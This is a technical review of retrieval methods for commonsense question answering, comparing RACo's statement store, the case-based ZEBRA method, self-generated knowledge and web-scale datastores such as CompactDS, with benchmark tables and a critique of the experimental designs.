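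However, the graph systems started from a different language model, so the comparison is not a fair test of text against graphs. *GreaseLM* reports a score of 74.2% for its system, which added ConceptNet to RoBERTa-large, and 68.7% for RoBERTa-large without a graph, a gain of 5.5 points. The text store added 5.6 points to T5-large, which scored 70.1% without retrieval. These CommonsenseQA results therefore give no reason to think that 21 million statements helped more than a graph, although that benchmark favours ConceptNet. The choice of test questions also matters, since QA-GNN's scores on two CommonsenseQA test sets differ by more than RACo's lead over GreaseLM.

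On OpenBookQA, the ranking of the systems depends on which version of each is compared. GreaseLM scored 84.8%, far above RACo's 71.3%, when it started from AristoRoBERTa, a model based on RoBERTa-large that also receives science facts selected for each question. AristoRoBERTa scored 78.4% without a graph, while *QA-GNN* reports 64.8% for RoBERTa-large. The two models may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that well-chosen statements can help much more than RACo's general store did. Choosing good statements is unusually easy for OpenBookQA, because its writers started from a short book of facts that researchers can search. UNICORN, which consults nothing when it answers, scored 70.0%, close to RACo's score.

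RACo has a much clearer lead on CREAK. GreaseLM, which uses ConceptNet, did about as well as T5-large with no outside source, while RACo gained almost seven points. ConceptNet contains little about the named entities in CREAK's claims. Retrieval also raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2.0 by seven points to 61.8%, which is still low for a test where guessing gives 50%.

RACo's gains on CommonsenseQA 2.0 varied widely by type of statement. Accuracy on the development set rose by 8.3 points overall, but by 15.3 points on comparisons and 18.5 points on statements with a condition. One comparison stated that a private college usually has fewer students than a public university. T5-large labeled this false, but RACo retrieved sentences saying that private schools are usually small and that universities are larger than most colleges, and correctly labeled it true. ConceptNet and ATOMIC have no relation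 for such comparisons, so this is good evidence that free text can fill a gap that adding more triples of the same kinds would not.

In the writing tasks, RACo's advantage was smaller, but readers noticed it. One task is to explain why a statement makes no sense, for example "the sun made my t-shirt wet". T5-large only wrote that the sun is hot. RACo retrieved a sentence about the sun drying wet clothes, and wrote that the sun would dry the shirt instead of making it wet. Crowdworkers rated 50 outputs from this task and 50 from CommonGen. They scored RACo significantly higher on accuracy than the systems without retrieval, with little difference in fluency.

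### How accuracy changes with the store

Yu and colleagues tested different parts of the store on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and CREAK. They chose these two because crowdworkers and game players wrote the questions without drawing on an existing commonsense source, which makes the tests less likely to favour any one part of the store.

| Contents of the store | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.8% | 77.3% |
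| Human-written facts | 56.6% | 78.9% |
| Benchmark data | 56.7% | 78.9% |
| Web statements | 56.9% | 82.8% |
| Human-written facts and benchmark data | 57.5% | 79.1% |
| Human-written facts and web statements | 58.2% | 82.5% |
| Benchmark data and web statements | 58.4% | 83.0% |
| All three | 59.7% | 83.9% |

The full store did best on both tests, but the number of statements explains little of the difference. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, each of the three parts alone added about three points, and the web statements helped hardly more than the other two parts, although there are several times as many of them. All three together added 5.9 points. The parts must therefore have helped with partly different questions, since a part with the same knowledge as another would have added nothing.

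On CREAK, the web statements account for most of the gain. Adding the human-written facts to them lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Facts about particular things are more common on the web than in collections of general knowledge, which probably explains the difference between the two benchmarks. Adding the benchmark data to a store that already had the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points, so most of the improvement on the two benchmarks didn't depend on having benchmark questions in the store.

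The experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of content, because Yu and colleagues didn't test random samples of different sizes from the same source.

### Whether anyone writes the obvious down

A text store of any size may lack everyday facts because of reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured this bias using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although by US figures motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile travelled.

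They explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already assume that a man has two legs, so speakers rarely mention it. People also prefer to write about events that interest them, such as murder, rather than ordinary ones, such as breathing.

Gordon and Van Durme found 47,000 mentions of someone's spleen and 18.5 million of someone's eyes. Counts like these are a serious problem for a program that learns from how often it reads something, which might conclude that few people have a spleen. They are less of a problem for retrieval, because a retriever only has to find one good sentence about the spleen in the store.

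Retrieval cannot help with facts that nobody states. Gordon and Van Durme think some basic knowledge is never stated, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once or that people can't walk through walls. Text often implies such knowledge. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often do. But a retriever trained on plain explanations may score these sentences as irrelevant, and even if it returns one, the reader still has to infer the general fact.

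Builders of knowledge bases can avoid reporting bias in text by asking people to write obvious facts down, as Open Mind Common Sense and ATOMIC did. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) treat the bias as overcome by such collections. That seems too optimistic, because ConceptNet covered so few human-written sentences about everyday concepts.

Their experiment suggests why asking only partly solves the problem. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. The table shows the share of captions that contained each kind of information.

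| Instructions | Positions | Counts | What is absent | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for any of the four | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Positions and counts, first version | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| Positions and counts, second version | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| All four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

People supplied what the instructions asked for and mostly kept omitting the rest. Kamath and colleagues also found that asking for longer captions produced more of what people already tended to mention, and that captions written by a language model had similar omissions. The study is about images, so applying it to stores of everyday facts is an inference. If it does apply, a store of deliberately written statements will lack the kinds of fact its builders didn't think to ask for, just as a fixed list of relations does.

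Deliberately written material, in the form of human-written facts and benchmark data, makes up less than a third of RACo's store. Yu and colleagues took the web statements from collections that other researchers had assembled for science questions or filtered for general statements, so these also differ from ordinary prose. Textbooks and reference works often state what an adult reader already knows. This fits Gordon and Van Durme's view that reporting bias varies by genre, and may explain why the web statements helped as much as they did.

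Large language models have also learned some of the facts that writers leave out. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models about the typical colours of objects. Writers tend to mention an object's colour when it is unusual, and earlier studies had found that smaller models exaggerate this bias. Liu and colleagues found that very large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some forms of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also describes the improvement as partial. A statement about the colour of bananas therefore helps a large model less than a small one.

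### When more statements make the answers worse

Retrieving more statements makes it more likely that the reader model receives a useful one, but also adds irrelevant ones. On CommonGen, RACo's scores first rose with the number of retrieved statements, then levelled off on one measure and fell on the benchmark's main one. Memory use kept growing, so Yu and colleagues settled on ten. Retrieval also lowered accuracy on some kinds of question in CommonsenseQA 2.0, such as those about reasons. Some questions describe a particular situation, which a general fact from the store can contradict.

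Dutta and colleagues found a stronger effect with small models that answer questions about images. They searched about 1.5 million Open Mind Common Sense statements for facts to add to each question. One fact worked best, and accuracy fell as they added more. In one experiment, the model ViLT answered by majority vote using the retrieved facts, and its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 69.1% on the CRIC benchmark and from 24.0% to 13.5% on the AOKVQA benchmark.

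Dutta and colleagues got better results when they gave Llama-3.1-8B the retrieved facts and a description of the image, and had it write a short explanation for the smaller model to use as input. This raised ViLT's accuracy to 75.0% on CRIC and 28.2% on AOKVQA. For another small model, FLAVA, it raised accuracy on AOKVQA from 33.1% to 47.9%. Much of the knowledge in these explanations presumably came from Llama itself. But when they left out the retrieved facts, its explanations for CRIC were less similar to the ones people had written, so the store also contributed something.

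A program could also decide for each question whether to use outside knowledge at all. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) tests this on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its statements come from large language models instead of a store, but the problem is the same. One statement, that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, led the model to accept a conclusion that didn't follow. Using statements only where they were judged helpful gave the largest improvements, between 3.9% and 8.5%. These figures mainly show what good selection could achieve, because a working system would have to identify the questions that benefit without privileged information, and that problem remains unsolved.

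### Searching for the missing step

The statements most similar to a question are not always the ones a reader needs. For the question about the fox and the hen house, the most similar statements are likely to be about where foxes live, not about foxes killing hens.

In *Reasoning in Action*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) try to find such statements for use in conversation. They search a version of GenericsKB with about a million sentences. COMET first writes guesses about what has happened or what a speaker may want. The program then moves from one sentence to another that mentions the same concept or a related one, for up to three steps. It looks first for sentences that connect the concepts in the conversation, then for ones that support COMET's guesses.

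In tests on everyday dialogues, the method retrieved more varied knowledge than ordinary dense retrieval, and the knowledge was closer to the reasoning in the human conversations. The variety comes partly from the score that guides the search, which rewards long sentences and penalises ones that resemble earlier picks. The score doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Dialogues have no single right answer, so the results don't show whether the method would improve accuracy on everyday questions.

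### A store that anyone can edit and a reader that needs training

An engineer can add a fact to RACo by writing a sentence and computing its vector, which is why Yu and colleagues call the knowledge "plug-and-play".

Users can add knowledge to RACo without retraining, but they have to train the reader again to use the store for a new kind of task or to replace T5 with a newer model. Yu and colleagues trained T5-large for 20,000 steps on each task, using the retrieved statements along with the questions. The retriever also needs examples of questions paired with suitable statements, and Yu and colleagues name learning without such pairs as a problem for future work.

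The training doesn't invalidate the gain over T5-large alone, since that model was also trained on each benchmark. But the reader was trained with imperfect search results, so it could learn which statements to use and which to ignore. A frozen model gets no such training, and when Molfese and colleagues gave newer frozen models statements retrieved using RACo's method, accuracy often fell.

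## Retrieving solved examples instead of facts

ZEBRA, which Molfese and colleagues built in 2024, retrieves solved questions and explanations of their answers instead of statements. The language model imitates these examples to write its own explanation of the new question. It is meant to answer from that explanation, not to find the answer in the examples. The approach draws on case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that dates from the early 1980s.

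### Solving a problem by recalling a similar one

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a doctor whose patient reminds him of another he treated two weeks earlier. If the two share important symptoms, and not just the colour of their hair, he can start from the earlier diagnosis and treatment. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Retrieve the stored cases most similar to the new problem.
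2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the solution if it fails when tested.
4. Retain whatever may be useful for later problems.

A store of cases can therefore grow as people use it. Aamodt and Plaza also argue that it is usually easier to store a concrete experience than to generalise from it. Cyc's staff had to find the right level of generality for each fact they entered, but a case can go into the store as it happened.

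Retrieval then becomes the difficult step. Some early programs compared only the surface features of problems, while others compared their meaning, which required a large body of general knowledge and so brought back the problem of coverage. A modern vector retriever avoids some of this work because it has learned from text which questions resemble each other.

A solved example can help even if the store lacks the exact fact. To answer the CommonsenseQA question "Where would I not want a fox?", a program needs to know that foxes kill hens. Another question in the dataset is about a weasel that keeps getting into chicken eggs, and an explanation of its answer might mention that weasels eat eggs. This example could lead a language model to consider what a fox does to a farmer's property, and the model can then write down the missing fact if it learned about foxes and hens in training.

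In this example, the case shows which kind of fact is needed, and the model supplies the fact. If the model has never learned that foxes kill hens, the case about the weasel won't help. Case retrieval therefore fills gaps in a store mainly by drawing on what the model has already learned.

### Cases that contain database queries

*Case-Based Reasoning for Natural Language Queries over Knowledge Bases* (Das, Zaheer and colleagues, 2021) uses cases to answer factual questions with data from Freebase. Each case pairs a question with a database query that finds its answer. A neural network reads the new question and 20 retrieved cases and writes a new query by reusing parts of the retrieved queries.

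The retriever looks for questions about the same relation, even if they concern different people. "Who is Rihanna's brother?" is a better match for "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?" than "Who is Justin Bieber's father?", because the two questions about brothers need almost the same query. Das and colleagues hid some of the names during training to teach the retriever this.

The system also has a revise step. If the new query uses a relation that the graph doesn't have for that entity, a program replaces it with the most similar one that exists. For example, Freebase records the siblings of real people and of fictional characters under different relations, so a query copied from a question about a real person may need this correction to work for a fictional character.

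On the CWQ questions, the system got 67.1% exactly right. T5-11B, a much larger model that wrote queries without cases, got 52.4%, or 55.6% with the same revise step. When an expert added a few solved questions, the system could use relations absent from its training data without retraining. But the answers still came from Freebase, so cases could help the system write a query but couldn't supply facts missing from the graph. *CBR-iKB* (2022) adapts the method to incomplete knowledge bases. It ranks the retrieved solutions and discards those whose route to the answer was probably spurious.

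### Models that write their own knowledge

Database queries can seldom answer everyday questions. In another line of work, a language model writes relevant statements without using a knowledge store, and then the same model or another one answers the question. Four methods of this kind preceded ZEBRA, and they differ mainly in what people have to prepare and which models need training.

*Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) presents Self-Talk, a method that needs no training but requires people to write templates for each benchmark. One template begins a question with "What is the purpose of". For a text about two graduates looking for work, the model might complete it as "What is the purpose of the internship?" and then complete a matching answer, such as "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs". The program tries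 many such answers and keeps the one that gives any of the benchmark question's options the highest probability.

Self-Talk improved accuracy on four of six benchmarks but lowered it on CommonsenseQA, from 37.2% to 32.4% for the best combination of models. People also judged many of the statements it added unhelpful or false, even among those that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the added text contained useful knowledge.

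Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the templates with five human-written examples for each benchmark. One pairs a question about how many wings penguins have with the statements that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a kind of bird. After reading the examples, GPT-3 writes up to 20 statements k₁, ..., k_M about the new question q. A second model answers with each statement in turn, and once with none (k₀). The program picks the option with the highest probability in any of these attempts:

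â = argmax_a max_m p(a | q, k_m).

Adding generated statements raised the accuracy of an untrained T5-11B on CommonsenseQA from 39.9% to 47.3%. For a version already trained on question answering, accuracy rose only from 85.2% to 85.3%. The generator also had to be large. On a test about numbers in everyday life, statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 added 10.5 points and those from a 6.7-billion-parameter version added 5.0, while two smaller versions gave no significant improvement.

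Rainier, described by Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *Rainier*, is a small generator with 770 million parameters. It first learns to imitate statements from GPT-3, then trains by reinforcement learning to write ones that help a frozen answering model. Let m(q) be the right answer's lead in score over the best wrong answer, and m(q, k) the lead after the model has read statement k. The reward is

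r = ½ [tanh m(q, k) − tanh m(q)].

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the reward is close to 1 when a statement turns a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one, and close to −1 when it does the reverse. On CommonsenseQA, Rainier's statements raised the answering model's accuracy from 61.4% to 67.2%, compared with 66.3% for statements from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

*Crystal* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) trains one model both to write statements that help it answer a question and to answer from those statements, alternating between the two tasks. Asked what comes from cows, the model writes "Cows produce milk" and then chooses "nutritious fluid". Across ten benchmarks, Crystal scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than models of the same size trained to answer directly. Because the training also changes the answering model, it can't be used to improve a frozen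 model.

### How ZEBRA works

ZEBRA also has a model write explanations, but it chooses the examples separately for each question. If Q is the question and C its answer choices, the system works as follows:

1. The retriever compares (Q, C) with the question and choices of every stored case, using the dot product of their vectors, and returns the k most similar cases e₁, ..., e_k. Each case also contains a list of explanations.
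2. The language model reads these cases and the new question, and writes new explanations X according to p_θ(X | e₁, ..., e_k, Q, C).
3. The same model reads the question, the choices and X, and picks the answer A = argmax_{c ∈ C} p_θ(c | Q, C, X).

The language model is frozen, so θ stays the same throughout. The cases affect the answer only through X, because the model's input in the third step doesn't include them.

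In the second step, the model is instructed to write explanations of at most 15 words that support the most likely option and refute the others. It therefore has to favour an option while writing them. If its first guess is wrong, it may write explanations that support the wrong answer and then rely on them to choose that answer.

Only the retriever needs training. It is an encoder with about 109 million parameters, which Molfese and colleagues trained further on CommonsenseQA. They treated two questions as a match if both had the same concept label in that benchmark, such as "river", and used the same retriever for every benchmark and language model.

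This teaches the retriever to find questions about the same thing, whereas the training in the Freebase system favoured questions that need the same kind of answer. For the question about the fox, ZEBRA's retriever would tend to rank another question about foxes above the one about the weasel, even if the weasel question were more instructive. Molfese and colleagues acknowledge that matching by concept may not suit every kind of question.

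ZEBRA uses only the first two steps of case-based reasoning. It doesn't check or repair its explanations, and it doesn't add the questions it answers to the store. So the store is as fixed as ConceptNet when a question arrives, although the explanations can use facts that aren't in the store.

### Where the explanations come from

The cases come from the training sets of CommonsenseQA, CommonsenseQA 2.0, OpenBookQA, ARC, PIQA, WinoGrande and QASC. Training sets include the right answers but usually no explanations. CommonsenseQA is an exception, because other researchers had already collected human-written explanations for its questions in a dataset called ECQA.

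Molfese and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write the rest. They gave it each question with its choices and correct answer, and asked for a sentence supporting or refuting each choice. The team's published code uses these silver explanations in its example run on CommonsenseQA too. Gemini sometimes limited its output on sensitive subjects such as drugs and violence, so the store may be weaker on those subjects.

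Showing Gemini the answers makes its explanations more reliable, and it doesn't reveal the test answers because the test questions aren't in the store. It does require a collection of questions that people have already answered. Writing the explanations takes little effort, but for a subject without such a collection, people would first have to supply the questions and answers.

### A question that worked and one that failed

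Molfese and colleagues illustrate the method with a CommonsenseQA question that asks where a revolving door lets people go both ways and also serves as a security measure. The choices are a bank, New York, a store, a library and a hotel lobby.

The retriever finds a case about where to find a revolving door in a place where people spend the night. According to its explanation, revolving doors are common in hotel lobbies and banks. The language model then writes that banks use revolving doors for security and answers "bank".

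The stored explanation links revolving doors to banks, which is much of what is needed to answer the question, but it doesn't mention security, so the model had to add that itself. The two questions also share three of their five choices and may well come from the same set of ConceptNet triples. A store for everyday use would seldom contain such a close match.

A model can also write an explanation that is true but supports the wrong answer. For a question about what the feathers of rainforest birds look like, the right answer is "very colourful". Llama-3 wrote that rainforests are dense and dark, and that dark colours help birds blend in. Three people rated this explanation relevant and factually correct, but also harmful, since it supports the wrong option "dark".

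The explanation contains no false statements, so a program that checked for them wouldn't find the problem. Explaining why something would make sense doesn't show whether it is usually the case, and this explanation omits the fact that many rainforest birds are brightly coloured despite the advantages of camouflage.

### Results on CommonsenseQA

Molfese and colleagues tested four frozen models with 3.8 to about 8 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows the results when they gave the models the human-written explanation of the test question itself.

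| Model | No cases | 1 case | 5 cases | 20 cases | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.2 | 68.2% | 68.6% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| Phi-3-Small | 77.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3 | 73.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 73.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 72.8% | 94.9% |
| Average | 73.2% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 94.0% |

With five cases, every model improved, by 3.7 points on average. Retrieving only one case gave more than half of that gain. Twenty cases helped less than five, and Phi-3-Mini scored slightly lower with twenty than with none. As with retrieved statements, more text isn't always better, perhaps because lower-ranked cases are less relevant to the question.

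Molfese and colleagues chose k = 5 from these same results, which slightly favours the method. The choice hardly matters here, since using three cases gave an average of 76.7%.

The 94.0% is a poor estimate of how much a model could gain from better knowledge, because the people who wrote those explanations knew the answers and often gave them away. For "What could go on top of wood?", the explanation is that carpet could go on top of wood. A model can answer by picking the option mentioned in that sentence, without learning anything about carpets or wood. Molfese and colleagues attribute most of the increase to this shortcut.

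### Comparison with retrieved statements

To compare solved examples with plain facts, Molfese and colleagues trained a second retriever with RACo's method and gave the same four models the statements it found. The models were more accurate with ZEBRA at every number of retrieved items, except for Phi-3-Mini at 20. With the statements, Mistral-v0.2, Llama-3 and Phi-3-Mini often scored lower than without retrieval, but Phi-3-Small did not.

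Molfese and colleagues conclude that models need explanations reasoned out for the particular question, and that general facts may not be enough. The result fits this conclusion, but the two methods also differ in how the model uses what is retrieved. In ZEBRA, the model reads the retrieved examples, writes an explanation tailored to the question, and answers from that. In the other method, it answers directly from the retrieved statements, with no earlier step for discarding irrelevant ones.

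A fairer test would let the model write explanations after reading the statements. In the image tests by Dutta and colleagues, explanations written this way raised accuracy where the facts alone had lowered it. Part of ZEBRA's advantage over statements could therefore come from writing explanations.

### Comparison with the earlier generators

Molfese and colleagues also gave statements from each of the four earlier methods to Llama-3 and measured its average accuracy over eight benchmarks, counting the easy and hard parts of ARC as two benchmarks.

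| Source of the added text | What people prepare for a new benchmark | Part that needs training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 74.4% |
| Self-Talk | Templates | None | 73.8% |
| Generated knowledge prompting | Five examples | None | 74.2% |
| Rainier | Nothing | Generator | 72.0% |
| Crystal, 3 billion parameters | Nothing | Generator and reader together | 72.8% |
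| Crystal, 11 billion parameters | Nothing | Generator and reader together | 74.1% |
| ZEBRA | A set of solved questions, if the store has none that suit | Retriever | 78.7% |

None of the earlier methods improved on Llama-3's unaided average. ZEBRA raised it by 4.3 points.

The low scores for Rainier and Crystal are not surprising. Both started from T5, a much older model than Llama-3. Rainier's training rewarded statements that helped another T5-based model, and Crystal's rewarded statements that helped Crystal itself. Llama-3 may already know most of what they write, so their mistakes may hurt it more than their correct statements help. The comparisons with Self-Talk and generated knowledge prompting are more informative, because Llama-3 wrote the text for both. However, the original work on these two methods didn't cover all eight benchmarks, so Molfese and colleagues had to extend the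 methods to the rest, and the scores may depend on how well they did so.

ZEBRA also had far more examples. For each benchmark, it could search a training set of solved questions in the same format as the test, whereas generated knowledge prompting had five fixed examples and the unaided Llama-3 had none. The results don't include a test in which Llama-3 gets five retrieved questions with their answers and answers directly. Such a test would show how much the explanations help beyond the solved examples alone.

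### What people thought of the explanations

Three people rated Llama-3's explanations for 100 randomly chosen CommonsenseQA questions. They knew the right answers but not each other's ratings. All three called 96 of the explanations relevant, 88 factually correct and 74 helpful. Thirteen were considered harmful by at least one rater, and 6 of these by all three.

Llama-3 is thus usually accurate about everyday matters when it writes this way. But the helpfulness rating adds little information beyond the accuracy score. Raters called an explanation helpful if it supported the right answer, and the model writes explanations to support the option it favours. The share of helpful explanations (74%) should therefore be close to the share of right answers (78.7%), as it is here.

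The study also included no ratings of explanations that Llama-3 wrote without cases, so we can't tell whether the cases made its explanations more accurate. Liu and colleagues reported similar ratings for generated knowledge prompting (83% of statements factual, 72% helpful and 13% harmful), but they used other benchmarks and rated only statements that had changed whether an answer was right, so the two sets of ratings aren't comparable.

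### What causes the gain

The cases could help because their content is relevant, because they show the model what a good explanation looks like, or because they pass on knowledge from Gemini. The most direct test would be to replace the retrieved cases with random ones from the same training set, which would have the same format and source but would rarely concern the same concept. If random cases raised accuracy just as much, the retriever would be unnecessary.

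Molfese and colleagues report no such test. The nearest substitute is generated knowledge prompting, which uses the same examples for every question in a benchmark. It barely changed Llama-3's average score, which suggests that a few fixed examples aren't enough and that the choice of cases matters. This evidence is indirect because the examples also differ in form. Those in generated knowledge prompting pair a question with a fact that doesn't directly answer it, while ZEBRA's cases list the answer choices and give reasons for one of them.

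Liu and colleagues tested random text, but not random cases. They had GPT-3 write sentences without seeing the question, then gave them to the untrained T5-11B. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 39.9% to 21.8%, close to chance. On QASC, random sentences made little difference. Extra text alone therefore doesn't help, but the question about format remains open because a random sentence doesn't show a model how to explain an answer.

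Some of the gain probably comes from knowledge passed on from Gemini. When the retriever finds a question about the same concept, the model can copy facts from Gemini's explanation, as it may have done with the banks and revolving doors. This can't account for all of the gain, because more than half of the average gain on the other seven benchmarks remained when the cases came from CommonsenseQA with human-written explanations. The rest could have been lost because the explanations had a different author or because the questions were less similar.

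The gain may also come from the writing step, since ZEBRA lets the model compare the options in words instead of choosing a letter immediately. The results don't include a run with the same instructions but no cases, which would measure this effect. Writing first probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because Liu and colleagues described the benefit of step-by-step reasoning for commonsense questions as marginal in 2023, and neither Self-Talk nor generated knowledge prompting helped Llama-3 on average. But neither of these two methods asks the model to argue for one option and against the others.

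These experiments show at most that retrieved cases and a writing step together improve small frozen models on CommonsenseQA. They don't show how much of the improvement depends on finding the right cases.

### Past solutions and reasoning traces in mathematics

More recent studies of retrieved solutions mostly concern mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, tested a frozen Llama-3.1-8B with two stores, one of mathematical texts and one of solved problems. In one setup, a program retrieved five items before the model began. In the other, the model could pause to search at any point.

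| Test | Step-by-step reasoning, no retrieval | Retrieval at the start | Search on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% |

Retrieval at the start lowered accuracy on both tests, as retrieved statements often did for everyday questions. Here the model could reason in writing after reading the retrieved text, so written reasoning alone doesn't protect a frozen model from unhelpful material.

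Searching on demand sometimes supplied exactly what was missing. One problem required factoring an expression that included x⁴ + 4. Without retrieval, the model assumed that this part had no simpler factors and got the wrong answer. With the search option, it looked the question up, found that

x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2),

and solved the problem.

Such successes don't explain the net gain of 32 problems on MATH-500, however, because all of it came from problems on which the model didn't search. On the 38.8% of problems where it did search, the retrieval version gained 25 right answers and lost 25. Shakya and colleagues suggest that the decision not to search reflects the model's awareness of what it knows. That could explain why the model does well on these problems, but not why it does better than the same model without a search option. A likelier cause seems to be that the two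 versions had different instructions.

They emphasise that the model's accuracy was 63.7% on problems where it didn't search, 19.5 points above the accuracy of the version without retrieval on the full test. But the problems where it didn't search tended to be easier, since it searched on 14.0% of the easiest problems and 60.4% of the hardest. The published figures imply that the version without retrieval solved about 53% of those same problems, so the real difference is about 10 points.

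*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports much larger gains from retrieving reasoning traces, the working that a language model writes before its final answer. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, retrieving whole traces raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 53.3% to 73.3%, and splitting the traces into shorter pieces raised it to 80.0%. Shorter pieces also raised GPT-5's score from 86.7% to 91.7%, so the benefit isn't confined to weak models. This smaller gain is uncertain because each AIME paper has only 15 problems.

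Unlike ZEBRA, the study compared searching a model's full traces with searching only the final outputs that the same model had written for the same problems. Final outputs often helped, but full traces generally helped more. Since both stores covered the same problems, the difference must come from the additional working, not just from having seen a related problem.

This makes it more plausible that worked explanations can help a frozen model in ways that bare answers don't. It is weaker evidence about everyday questions. A competition problem can take many steps, and the method for one problem may also work for another with different numbers. But a longer chain of reasoning about the rainforest birds question could end in the same mistake, because answering it requires knowing what the birds look like.

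## Web-scale stores and how the benefit changes with the size of the model

RACo searches statements that researchers gathered for it, and ZEBRA searches solved questions from seven benchmarks. Both stores lack knowledge that wasn't in the sources their builders chose. One remedy is to search a store as broad as the text that language models train on, most of which comes from the public web. A poultry keeper has probably explained online how to keep foxes out of a hen house, even if nobody entered that into ConceptNet.

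A language model has already processed much of this text during training, so the benefit of retrieving it again depends on how much the model retained, which varies with model size.

### Rare facts and the first open trillion-token store

Language models learn common facts much more reliably than rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Removing these documents lowered accuracy most on questions that originally had many of them,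 which suggests that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

Making models larger improved their accuracy on rare facts, but slowly. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Giving smaller models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by word matching improved their accuracy without making them larger, especially on rare facts.

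The same study compared five text collections from different groups and found that the same trivia facts tended to be common or rare in all five, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding more web text to a store may therefore do little to improve its coverage of facts that people seldom write down.

Most early retrieval systems searched only Wikipedia, which has fewer than 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a store called MassiveDS with 1.4 trillion tokens, over 80% of them from the general web. Accuracy on two sets of trivia questions kept rising as they enlarged the store. With fewer than 100 billion tokens in the store, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 outperformed the 13-billion-parameter version, which had no retrieval.

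The store helped less on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy rose with the size of the store, but never enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one. Results on medical exam questions were mixed. Shao and colleagues suspected that these questions needed more reasoning and that the store lacked some of the right sources.

### Filtering and compressing the store

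MassiveDS was also impractical, needing over 12 terabytes of memory to answer a query without a delay of several minutes. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a store called CompactDS that runs on one large computer. It works as follows:

1. The builders filter the web text. They started with 894 billion words from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 172 billion, largely by selecting pages that a classifier rated as educational. They then added books, Wikipedia, teaching materials, academic papers, mathematics, computer code and discussion forums.
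2. An encoder turns each passage of 256 words into a vector, and a program compresses the vectors. It groups similar vectors into clusters, cuts each vector into short pieces, and replaces every piece with the code of a similar piece from a small table.
3. When a question arrives, the program searches the compressed vectors in the closest clusters and picks up to 1,000 candidates.
4. A larger encoder has also produced a full vector for every passage, and these vectors are on disk. The program compares the question with the full vectors of the candidates only, and gives the best three or ten passages to the language model.

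Compression is necessary because the store has 1.9 billion passages. Each vector consists of 768 numbers of four bytes each, so the uncompressed vectors would take up

1.9 × 10⁹ × 768 × 4 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹² bytes,

or nearly six terabytes. The compressed index needs 456 gigabytes, which is about 240 bytes per passage instead of 3,072.

Compressing the vectors loses little accuracy. When Lyu and colleagues ranked the candidates again with uncompressed vectors from the same encoder, the average score over their tests stayed about the same. Using the larger encoder for this step raised the average from 53.8% to 55.1%, so the improvement came from the encoder, not from undoing the compression. An even smaller index of 125 gigabytes lowered the average score by only one percentage point.

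The finished CompactDS store contains about 380 billion words. That is over a thousand times as many as RACo, whose 21 million statements total about 340 million words.

### What CompactDS added

Lyu and colleagues tested the store with Llama 3.1 8B, a frozen model with 8 billion parameters. Retrieval raised its accuracy by 33% on MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices), 19% on MATH (competition problems), 14% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 10% on MMLU. These gains are relative to the model's scores without retrieval. On MMLU Pro, for example, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 53.1%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points.

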